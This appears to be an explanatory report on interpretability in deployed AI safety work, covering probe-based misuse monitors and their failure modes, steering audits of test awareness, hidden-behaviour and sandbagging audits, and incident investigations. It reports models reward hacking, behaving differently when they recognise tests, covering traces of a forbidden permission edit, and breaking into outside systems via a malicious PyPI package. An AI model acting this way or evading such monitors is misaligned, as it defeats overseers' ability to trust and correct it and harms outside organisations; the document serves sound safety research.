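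This answer seems reasonable for a method whose promise can be tested quickly. It is weaker for work like the 2021 study, whose main application came from other people. A rule that each project must find its own use would reward such work too little. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability judged by the actions it makes possible, but they too make an exception for exploratory research.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. Researchers could build a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" in its reasoning. It might score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and miss every lie told without one. AxBench has a milder version of this problem, since a method that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection. The DeepMind team expects researchers to attack their own tests, try them on different data and replace them when they stop tracking the goal. That works as long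 as someone can tell when a test has stopped doing so, which will be hardest for models that don't exist yet.

A more basic disagreement is about what interpretability is for. Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model, so that no dangerous feature would be missed. For them, a list with unknown gaps is a serious failure. Others never expected a complete list and think that if interpretability can be useful at all, rough and partial versions should be useful already. Critics of the new approach complain that much of the safety field now aims only at small reductions in risk. Its defenders reply that most progress comes from small steps, and that several could add up to a large reduction.

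### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the AI start-up Goodfire, reopened the argument for fuller understanding with an essay published on 15 October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. If neurons mostly make sense by themselves, researchers can study the network directly, without first training an SAE to untangle it.

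Cammarata had helped produce the original evidence, which came from an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1. One well-known neuron in that network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

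The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its design but the same size and training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. The superposition hypothesis instead predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things.

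In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of language-model neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates, from preliminary checks of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. (A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each side counts as a pole.) About 7% more have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

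On this account, many neurons that seem to do several things started by doing one thing and then began doing related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge could count those as separate jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this, treats the figure as a rough guide and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

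Other research from 2026 still favours SAEs on this point. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features with neurons and, according to Jørgensen and Hansen, concluded that the features are more likely to have a single meaning. Both claims could be true, since SAE features may be clearer in meaning than neurons even if neurons are clear enough to work with. Reading neurons directly also avoids the SAE's reconstruction error.

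*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises further evidence from Goodfire's companion post. In models that use only some of their neurons for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised prediction loss by 2.9%. Automatically generated descriptions of neurons also helped predict when those neurons would be active. This second result is closer to a proxy task than a count of tidy neurons is, because a wrong description would predict poorly. But it doesn't show that reading neurons beats prompting or a linear probe at any practical job. testingthewaters praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' models, whose designs are secret.

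Some readers called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind AxBench, considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly, and IBTimes UK adds that he thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

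Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the two figures measure different things. A person could know nearly every word in a legal contract without knowing what it obliges anyone to do, and researchers could likewise label every neuron without knowing how millions of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, says that some readers have taken the claims too far, and plans to publish technical results on modern language models.

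OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

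## How probes became running monitors

Developers can get some use from a network's activations without a full account of how the network works. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept. By 2026, several AI companies were running probes as monitors, which score each exchange between a user and a model while the model is running. If the score is high, the company can block the answer or look at the exchange more closely.

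### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The *x* values are the activations for one token, the *w* values are the weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose a token has only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the probe has learned the weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2.0 and the constant −0.5. The total is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0, which gives a probability of about 0.73. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

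To train a probe, developers collect examples labelled "harmful" or "harmless", run them through the language model and record its activations. An algorithm then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until the probe's probabilities fit the labels. The developers then choose a threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also causes more false alarms.

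A probe scores each token in a text, so developers also have to decide how to combine the scores. The simplest way is to average them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Google DeepMind of probes that average the scores and of more elaborate ones.

Averaging over the whole text is less suitable for a monitor that has to stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Such a monitor needs a score at every token, but the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one user then asks for help with a weapon, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared opening, because one of the two exchanges is labelled "harmful". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic made the highest-scoring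 tokens count most in training, so the probe could give the opening a low score without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token would not set off an alarm.

Researchers first used probes to study networks. Anthropic later tested them in the laboratory on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had deliberately trained to pursue a dangerous hidden goal when a trigger appeared. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of examples as simple as yes and no answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the probes predicted the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. The monitors now in service mostly look for misuse by people instead, for which experts can write and label as many examples as they need.

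### Why probes are cheap

A language model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds only the work of computing a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe that reads all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, with 4,096 activations per layer. Each of these roughly 188,000 activations needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor takes about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

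An alternative to probes is to have a second language model read everything. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's original misuse classifiers, which were smaller than the model they monitored, still added 23.7% to computing costs.

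In an early experiment, researchers at Anthropic detected harmful content by reusing a model's activations and adding only one layer's worth of computation. Their method did slightly better than a separate classifier that needed about 25% extra computation. They advised against accepting the result until people had tried to defeat the method, which was still only being tested.

A company can get the full saving only if it can access the activations of the model it wants to monitor. A company that rents a proprietary model usually can't. It can run a small open-weight model alongside the main one and probe that instead, but it then has to pay to compute the small model's activations.

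### Which monitors are in use

According to Kramár and colleagues, probes now run in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Someone who asks how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, for example, may well be a student. Kramár and colleagues write that their research informed this deployment, so the probes in Gemini may differ from the ones they tested. The error rates they report come from test sets rather than live use.

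Anthropic built its system to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the company ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. In its post for general readers, Anthropic calls it simply a deployment. The trial is good evidence of how often the system would interrupt ordinary conversations, but not that it blocked anyone that month.

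The evidence that Anthropic uses probes against cyberattacks is more direct. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes to flag potential misuse of Claude in real time and expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, Anthropic used probes and restricted access to vetted partners, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of the model's system card.

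OpenAI monitors the use of its models inside the company so that its staff can intervene in unauthorised behaviour by AI agents before an incident escalates. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of the current system. The probes are followed by a model that reviews the traffic, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response.

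#### Personal data at Rakuten

The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents, so that it can filter the data out before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that runs alongside the main one. To protect customers' privacy, the developers trained the probes only on artificial messages, then tested them on real ones.

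Rakuten deployed probes that use SAE features. In most other comparisons, such probes have done no better than plain ones, but Rakuten's performed better than plain ones when moved from artificial to real messages. The main exception was English-only text.

The probes were also much cheaper than asking a large language model to find the personal data. For comparable performance, GPT-5 Mini cost about ten times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Asking Llama 3.1 8B was cheap, but its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the probe on the same model's activations. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of personal data that a method found and the share of its flags that were correct.) The activations therefore contained information that the model did not reliably provide when prompted.

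The simpler baseline here was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the developers fine-tuned for the task. It found as many items as the SAE probes did when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice for some purposes. It argues that a company already running Llama can add a probe for another kind of data at almost no cost, but would have to retrain a fine-tuned model or run a second one. This advantage matters only to a company that needs to detect several kinds of data.

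#### Goodfire's monitors for cheating and misuse

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has also built probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) covers the capable open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts on three common tests of AI agents. It counts copying a remembered solution as reward hacking, so the high rates partly reflect a broad definition.

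Goodfire reports that the probes caught cases that a language model missed when it read the models' written reasoning. It suggests that developers could use the probes to pause a training run when a model is cheating, or to find badly designed tasks that encourage cheating. Goodfire bases these proposals on tests and doesn't describe a monitor that a developer already relies on.

In autumn 2026, Goodfire's probes for monitoring malicious use reportedly caught 93% of malicious sessions on Kimi K3 and cost about $185 per million exchanges. The alternative, presumably a large language model reading the same exchanges, cost about $200,000 per million. These figures come from a company with a product to sell, and independent measurements would carry more weight.

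### How many alarms are real

A catch rate of 93% is hard to judge without knowing how often the monitor is wrong about harmless exchanges, and how rare the harmful ones are. Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its probe catches 93% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 93 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones:

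93 / (93 + 1,000) ≈ 8.5%

If the company blocked every exchange the probe flagged, it would interrupt about 11 harmless ones for each harmful one. The probe flags only a tiny share of harmless exchanges, but there are 9,999 of them for every harmful one, so most of its alarms are false.

A monitor for reward hacking can be useful even with a far less accurate probe. If a model cheats in half of its attempts, and a probe catches 80% of the cheating but wrongly flags 10% of the honest attempts, 89% of its alarms would be correct.

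#### A cheap probe and a costlier check

Companies usually deal with false alarms by sending whatever the probe flags to a slower and more accurate classifier, an arrangement researchers call a cascade. Suppose the second check in the example confirms 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 88 real alarms and 20 false ones, so about four in five are real. The slower classifier processes about 1,100 exchanges instead of a million.

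The second check can't recover the seven harmful exchanges that the probe missed. To miss fewer, the company can lower the probe's threshold, since a false alarm now leads only to a second check. But if the probe then caught 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000, the same second check would wrongly confirm about 1,000 of those harmless exchanges, and fewer than 9% of the final alarms would be real. A cascade with a low first threshold therefore needs a very accurate second stage.

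In Anthropic's one-month trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The second stage had to clear more than 99% of those exchanges to bring the whole system's flag rate down to 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic's original classifiers had flagged 0.38%.

Cunningham and colleagues give the 0.05% as a share of all queries, while Anthropic's post gives it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are almost equal if harmful queries are very rare, but in that case most of the flags must be false. In the invented example, with 100 harmful exchanges per million, at least 400 of the 500 flags would be false.

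A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the probe. If both mistake the same chemistry homework for a weapons request, the student is still refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate language-model classifier ranked suspicious exchanges less similarly than two language-model classifiers did. They therefore combined the scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, instead of letting the classifier overrule the probe.

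Most of the saving in computation comes from replacing the first stage with a probe. In an earlier version of Anthropic's cascade, a small language model screened all traffic, passed on about 10%, and accounted for about 77% of the system's computation. A probe does the same job with almost no computation, and passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% nearly halves the rest. Together, these changes reduce the system's computation to about an eighth of what it was, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation used by Claude Opus 4.

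Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds on a probe's score. It accepted prompts with low scores, flagged those with very high scores and sent only the rest to a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large.

#### Who gets the false alarms

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between users. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

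This is partly deliberate. When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. Students and professionals in the monitored fields are therefore the most likely to have a legitimate request held up.

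### When traffic differs from the training examples

A probe learns from a limited set of examples and can become much less accurate on traffic that differs from them. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of which were computer code. The table shows the share of harmful requests each monitor missed and the share of ordinary long prompts it wrongly flagged.

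| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
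| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

On very long prompts, the averaging probe missed nearly all attacks, up from about one in seven, because a harmful request makes up a tiny fraction of the tokens and barely affects the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still averages over the whole prompt, and it did almost as badly.

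One remedy is for the probe to keep a running average of its scores and use the highest value. This caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged more than an eighth of ordinary long prompts, because a stray high score is likely to occur somewhere in a million tokens. The same probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 17% of harmless single questions. The selected probe calculates a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. On long prompts, it missed few attacks and raised few false alarms.

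Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Developing a probe can therefore be expensive even if running it costs almost nothing. At Rakuten, Goodfire avoided this difficulty by splitting messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens. That works for finding phone numbers, but a harmful request may only make sense within a longer conversation.

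The change in length can also affect language models. Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, although the larger Flash did slightly better on them than on short ones. None of the monitors, whether probes or language models, performed well against deliberate attempts to defeat them. Anthropic had more success with weapons-related requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat its combined system and found one serious weakness.

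A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one particular model, so Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would need retraining for a successor. A separate classifier that reads text can keep working when the company replaces the model it monitors.

### Detection without explanation

A probe gives a score but no reason for it, so it is debatable whether such monitors are interpretability tools or just classifiers that take activations as input. Developers judge them by their misses and false alarms, much as they would judge a spam filter. Kramár and colleagues had an AI system, AlphaEvolve, generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. One of the two they chose for further tests has a complicated structure, and a developer can use it without understanding why it works.

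However, Anthropic writes that its monitors build on its interpretability research. A simple probe can also give a little more than a score. When the score is an average over tokens, a reviewer can see which tokens raised it. This shows the reviewer where to look in a long exchange, but not why the model's activations there resembled those in the harmful examples.

Goodfire also investigated what its signal for reward hacking represented. Its researchers used the difference-in-means method on simple artificial examples of code to find a direction in the activations, then looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another described a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into street maps by hiding information it would need later.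 Neither passage is a programming exercise, which suggests that the direction responds to gaming a measure in general rather than to a peculiarity of the training examples.

This kind of check is interpretability in the ordinary sense, and it could expose a probe that relies on a spurious cue. But Goodfire's title claims that models "know" when they are reward hacking, which is more than these passages alone can support. The direction could respond to text about cheating without influencing whether the model cheats, and testing for that influence would take a steering experiment. The same caution applies to Anthropic's comparison of the activations its probe reads to Claude's "gut intuitions".

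Several of the largest AI companies already use interpretability routinely, if the term covers any tool that reveals something about a model's behaviour from its internals, as probes do. Most of these monitors would not count under a stricter definition that requires a tool to give a person a reason for the behaviour.

Whether their use is consequential also depends partly on the definition. A monitor that blocks a request the model would have answered changes the outcome. But Orgad and colleagues count only decisions that people make in response to a finding, which excludes automatic blocks. OpenAI's system comes closer to meeting their definition because a person responds at its last stage.

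The main simpler alternative to a probe for monitoring misuse is a language model that reads the text. In the Gemini tests, Flash had a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe, and the case for using the probe there is mainly that it costs less to run. In Anthropic's trial, using a probe meant that a language model had to read only 5.5% of the traffic.

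## How developers use interpretability in audits and incident investigations

Besides running automatic monitors, AI developers examine activations by hand when they audit a model before release or investigate why one misbehaved. People weigh the results and may change a decision because of them. Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which relied on steering, is a well-documented example.

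### How steering works

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a very simple way to make a steering vector, the direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations or subtracts from them. For the concept of fiction, it works like this:

1. The model reads "The following is a fictional scenario." The researcher records its activations for the last token.
2. The model reads "The following is a real scenario." The researcher records the same activations again.
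3. The researcher subtracts the second list of activations from the first. Most of what the two sentences have in common cancels out, and the difference is the direction, *v*.
4. The model works on an actual test. At every token, software subtracts a multiple of *v* from the activations.

In symbols, where *x* is the list of activations during the test and *c* is the strength of the steering:

v = a(fictional) − a(real)

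new activations = x − c·v

Suppose the model has only three activations. They are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3 for the first sentence and 0.2, 0.6 and −0.3 for the second, so *v* is (1.0, −0.2, 0). If a token in the test has activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and *c* is 0.5, subtracting *cv* changes them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. Adding *cv* instead would push the model towards treating the text as fiction.

A single pair of sentences may differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. The difference-in-means method reduces this problem by averaging over many pairs.

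The researcher also has to choose a strength high enough to have an effect but not so high that the model writes nonsense. Anthropic adjusted the strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the answers coherent, and used a classifier to discard garbled answers. The company acknowledges that it needs a more systematic way to choose the strength.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

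Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 "honeypot" prompts. Each one gives the model a job and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting records that incriminate it. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved on about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Training might have made the model better behaved, or just better at recognising tests and behaving well in them.

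The researchers used SAE features to compare the finished model with an early version from the same training run. On the misalignment tests, the features whose activity had increased most included ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities", which suggested that the model had become more responsive to signs that it was being tested. But features for sinister AI characters and for prompts about misaligned AIs had become less active, which Anthropic took as a sign of real improvement.

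Another comparison used only the models' output scores. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier model:

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

If a word scores 2.0 in the new model and 1.5 in the old one, its amplified score is 2.5 when α is 1. With amplification, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was in a test more often, and often earlier in its answer. In one example, it mentioned a test only with amplification, so its logits may have contained signs of recognition that were missing from its unamplified answer.

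Neither comparison showed whether recognising a test changed what the model did. To find out, the researchers subtracted 14 directions and measured the effect of each. Ten came from SAE features and four from pairs of prompts like the one above. The table gives the results on three sets of tests.

| Test | Wrote that it was a test | Misbehaved without steering | Misbehaved with the most effective direction subtracted |
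|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. Most directions raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen features, and the model never misbehaved. The misbehaviour is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of large disturbances, although the control did not match the strength of the four directions from prompt pairs.

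In one honeypot, the model could delete incriminating files before a compliance scan, but it refused and didn't mention a test. After the researchers subtracted a "testing" direction, it deleted the files. Recognising a test may therefore affect the model's behaviour even when its answer doesn't mention one. But the steered model also skipped the written reasoning that usually comes before such an act, so Anthropic could not rule out that steering had simply made it reason less well.

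#### What the 8% means

The 8% figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and the prompts were just as artificial after steering as before, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests had hidden a true misbehaviour rate of 8%. The directions might also have contained something related to ethics, so that subtracting them made the model less ethical as well as less suspicious. Anthropic considers this less likely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour.

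The evidence suggests that the score of zero depended partly on the model recognising the tests, though how much is uncertain. The researchers sampled 1,000 honeypot answers from an earlier version of the model without steering it. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four main features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

Steering also had a larger effect on that earlier version, in some cases raising misbehaviour above Sonnet 4's rate. The finished model stayed below Sonnet 4's rate on both tests where steering had any effect. The gap was wide on the research-sabotage test, where Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, but only two or three percentage points on the honeypots, where the finished model misbehaved 8–9% of the time and Sonnet 4 11%.

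The researchers also tried steering in longer conversations, in which another AI model played the auditor and invented the scenarios. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a system on private user data despite a warning not to use it. Most of the increase in bad behaviour came from the model following harmful instructions, and it did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

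#### What followed from the audit

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described it as very likely one of the most trustworthy models available. In its conclusions on the white-box work, Anthropic called for more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release safety testing. It did not say whether any release decision depended on the result, or what rate of misbehaviour would have delayed the model. The finding may have persuaded people to approve a release they would otherwise have held back, which would count as consequential use, but Anthropic did not say that it did.

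The model's written answers showed that the tests had become unreliable, because it kept writing that it was being tested. Steering added an estimate of how much this recognition mattered, which could not be obtained by reading the answers. For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic left out the full results of three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model often recognised them as tests, according to a system card passage quoted by the software developer Willison. The main evidence for this change in reporting was the model's written output.

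### Tests in which somebody knows the answer

Auditors of a real model don't know beforehand what problems it has. If they find nothing, the model may be safe or their tools may be poor. Researchers therefore plant a problem in a model and ask auditors to find it.

In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams tried to find a model's hidden goal, and only the teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. But the exercise used one model and four teams, so a single skilled or unlucky team could have changed the result.

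In a larger study, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly did not reveal the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated them with different sets of tools, so the researchers could compare the tools on the same problems.

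The most effective tools were essentially black-box methods that had other language models write many different prompts for the model under investigation. They probably work because a hidden behaviour still has to appear in some situations, and varied prompts are more likely to produce one of them. For example, a model that favours one country might show this bias when asked to rank trading partners, even if its answers deny any loyalty.

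The result also depends on who uses the tools, and the investigator in AuditBench was an AI agent. An agent may find a list of active SAE features harder to act on than a transcript in which the model praises a particular government. A human expert might get more out of the same list. AuditBench therefore measures how useful each tool was to this agent, which can differ from how much information the tool provided.

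Models were also easier to audit when researchers had trained the behaviour into them with artificial documents rather than demonstrations, and harder when they had been trained more strongly not to confess. A tool's success on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore be weak evidence that it would work on behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared ten models and a blue team tried to work out which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. SAEs and probes showed promise, as did fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model's weights or activations to see whether it performs better. But the researchers tried these techniques only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

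With only ten models, that knowledge makes it easy to find a method that seems to work. Suppose five of the ten are sandbagging, and a researcher tries 100 unrelated scores that are really just noise. There are 252 ways to choose five models out of ten, so each score has a 1 in 252 chance of putting all five sandbaggers at the top:

1 − (251/252)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

The researcher would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one apparently perfect detector among them. Real techniques are not just noise, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that their success after the game is not strong evidence that they would have let the blue team win. One team and ten models were also too few to estimate detection rates. People were still better at this work than automated agents, which is another reason to be careful with results that depend on an agent.

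### Interpretability in recent system cards

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote openly that it was in a test, but activations are more valuable when a model's written account of its behaviour is misleading. Anthropic reported such a case with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the model inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the traces and described this as harmless tidying. The researchers found that features for "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" were active. A tool that translates activations into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for the step.

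The forbidden edit was visible without any of these tools. The activations helped in judging whether the tidying was innocent, and they are useful evidence because the written explanation suggested that it was. But a suspicious person who read the transcript might also have guessed that it was a cover-up, and a tool that puts activations into words may produce a similar guess from the same visible actions. Transformer also reports that Anthropic called such cover-ups extremely rare.

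Anthropic has also kept checking whether its models recognise tests. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model's activations appear largely to distinguish tests from real use, and that the model writes about being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. So far this recognition has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour, though Anthropic considers the trend worth watching closely. These repeated checks suggest that one developer uses interpretability tools routinely. As with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic describes a concern but does not say that it delayed the model's release.

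### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and it later found a fourth. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

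In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 created an email account and published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, probably all belonging to security companies that examine new packages. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. In a longer investigation, its researchers compared those statements with other evidence.

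#### Evidence from text and behaviour

The researchers first read what Mythos 5 had written during the exercise. It clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. They then showed the same pieces of evidence, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the situation made it interpret the evidence differently during the exercise.

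They also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% of the time when told that nobody running the exercise would read the answer. The wording of the questions affected the replies, so a single answer does not reliably show what the model would have said under other conditions.

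In the most informative experiments, the researchers edited the transcript and let the model continue. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still continued its actions outside the exercise at about the same rate as before, roughly 45%. When they added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

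A reminder to attack only the listed targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gave it a tendency to continue what it was doing, which could override the instruction.

Anthropic uses the word "interpretability" only for its work on activations. In a broader sense, the word also covers editing an input to see whether the output changes, which explains a model's behaviour by the same logic as a counterfactual explanation of a refused loan. Such edits produced some of the strongest evidence in the investigation, without any examination of the model's internals.

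#### Evidence from activations

The researchers also used two tools that read activations. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, turns activations into a paragraph of text. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps", in a large collection of text. An NLA's text can contain fabrications, and the lens gives only a score for each word, so Anthropic has more confidence when both tools indicate the same concept.

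In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. No such words appeared in the text itself. The NLA gave a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions, or 19%, in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation. In one, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA's text described a real one.

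These results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the evidence is thin. The lens results differ by only 3.4 percentage points. The 19% is hard to judge without knowing how often an NLA's output describes something as real during a simulated exercise.

The NLA also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, or 4%. For some of these answers, it described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that the model was arguing in these answers that its surroundings were simulated, so the NLA may only have been describing the visible text.

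The tools gave a somewhat different result for an unreleased research model that had broken into several outside systems. The model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and had wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The NLA found a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point in the model's transcript, but the tools otherwise found no evidence in its written reasoning that it was hiding doubts. This counts slightly in the tools' favour, since they did not find deception everywhere the researchers looked.

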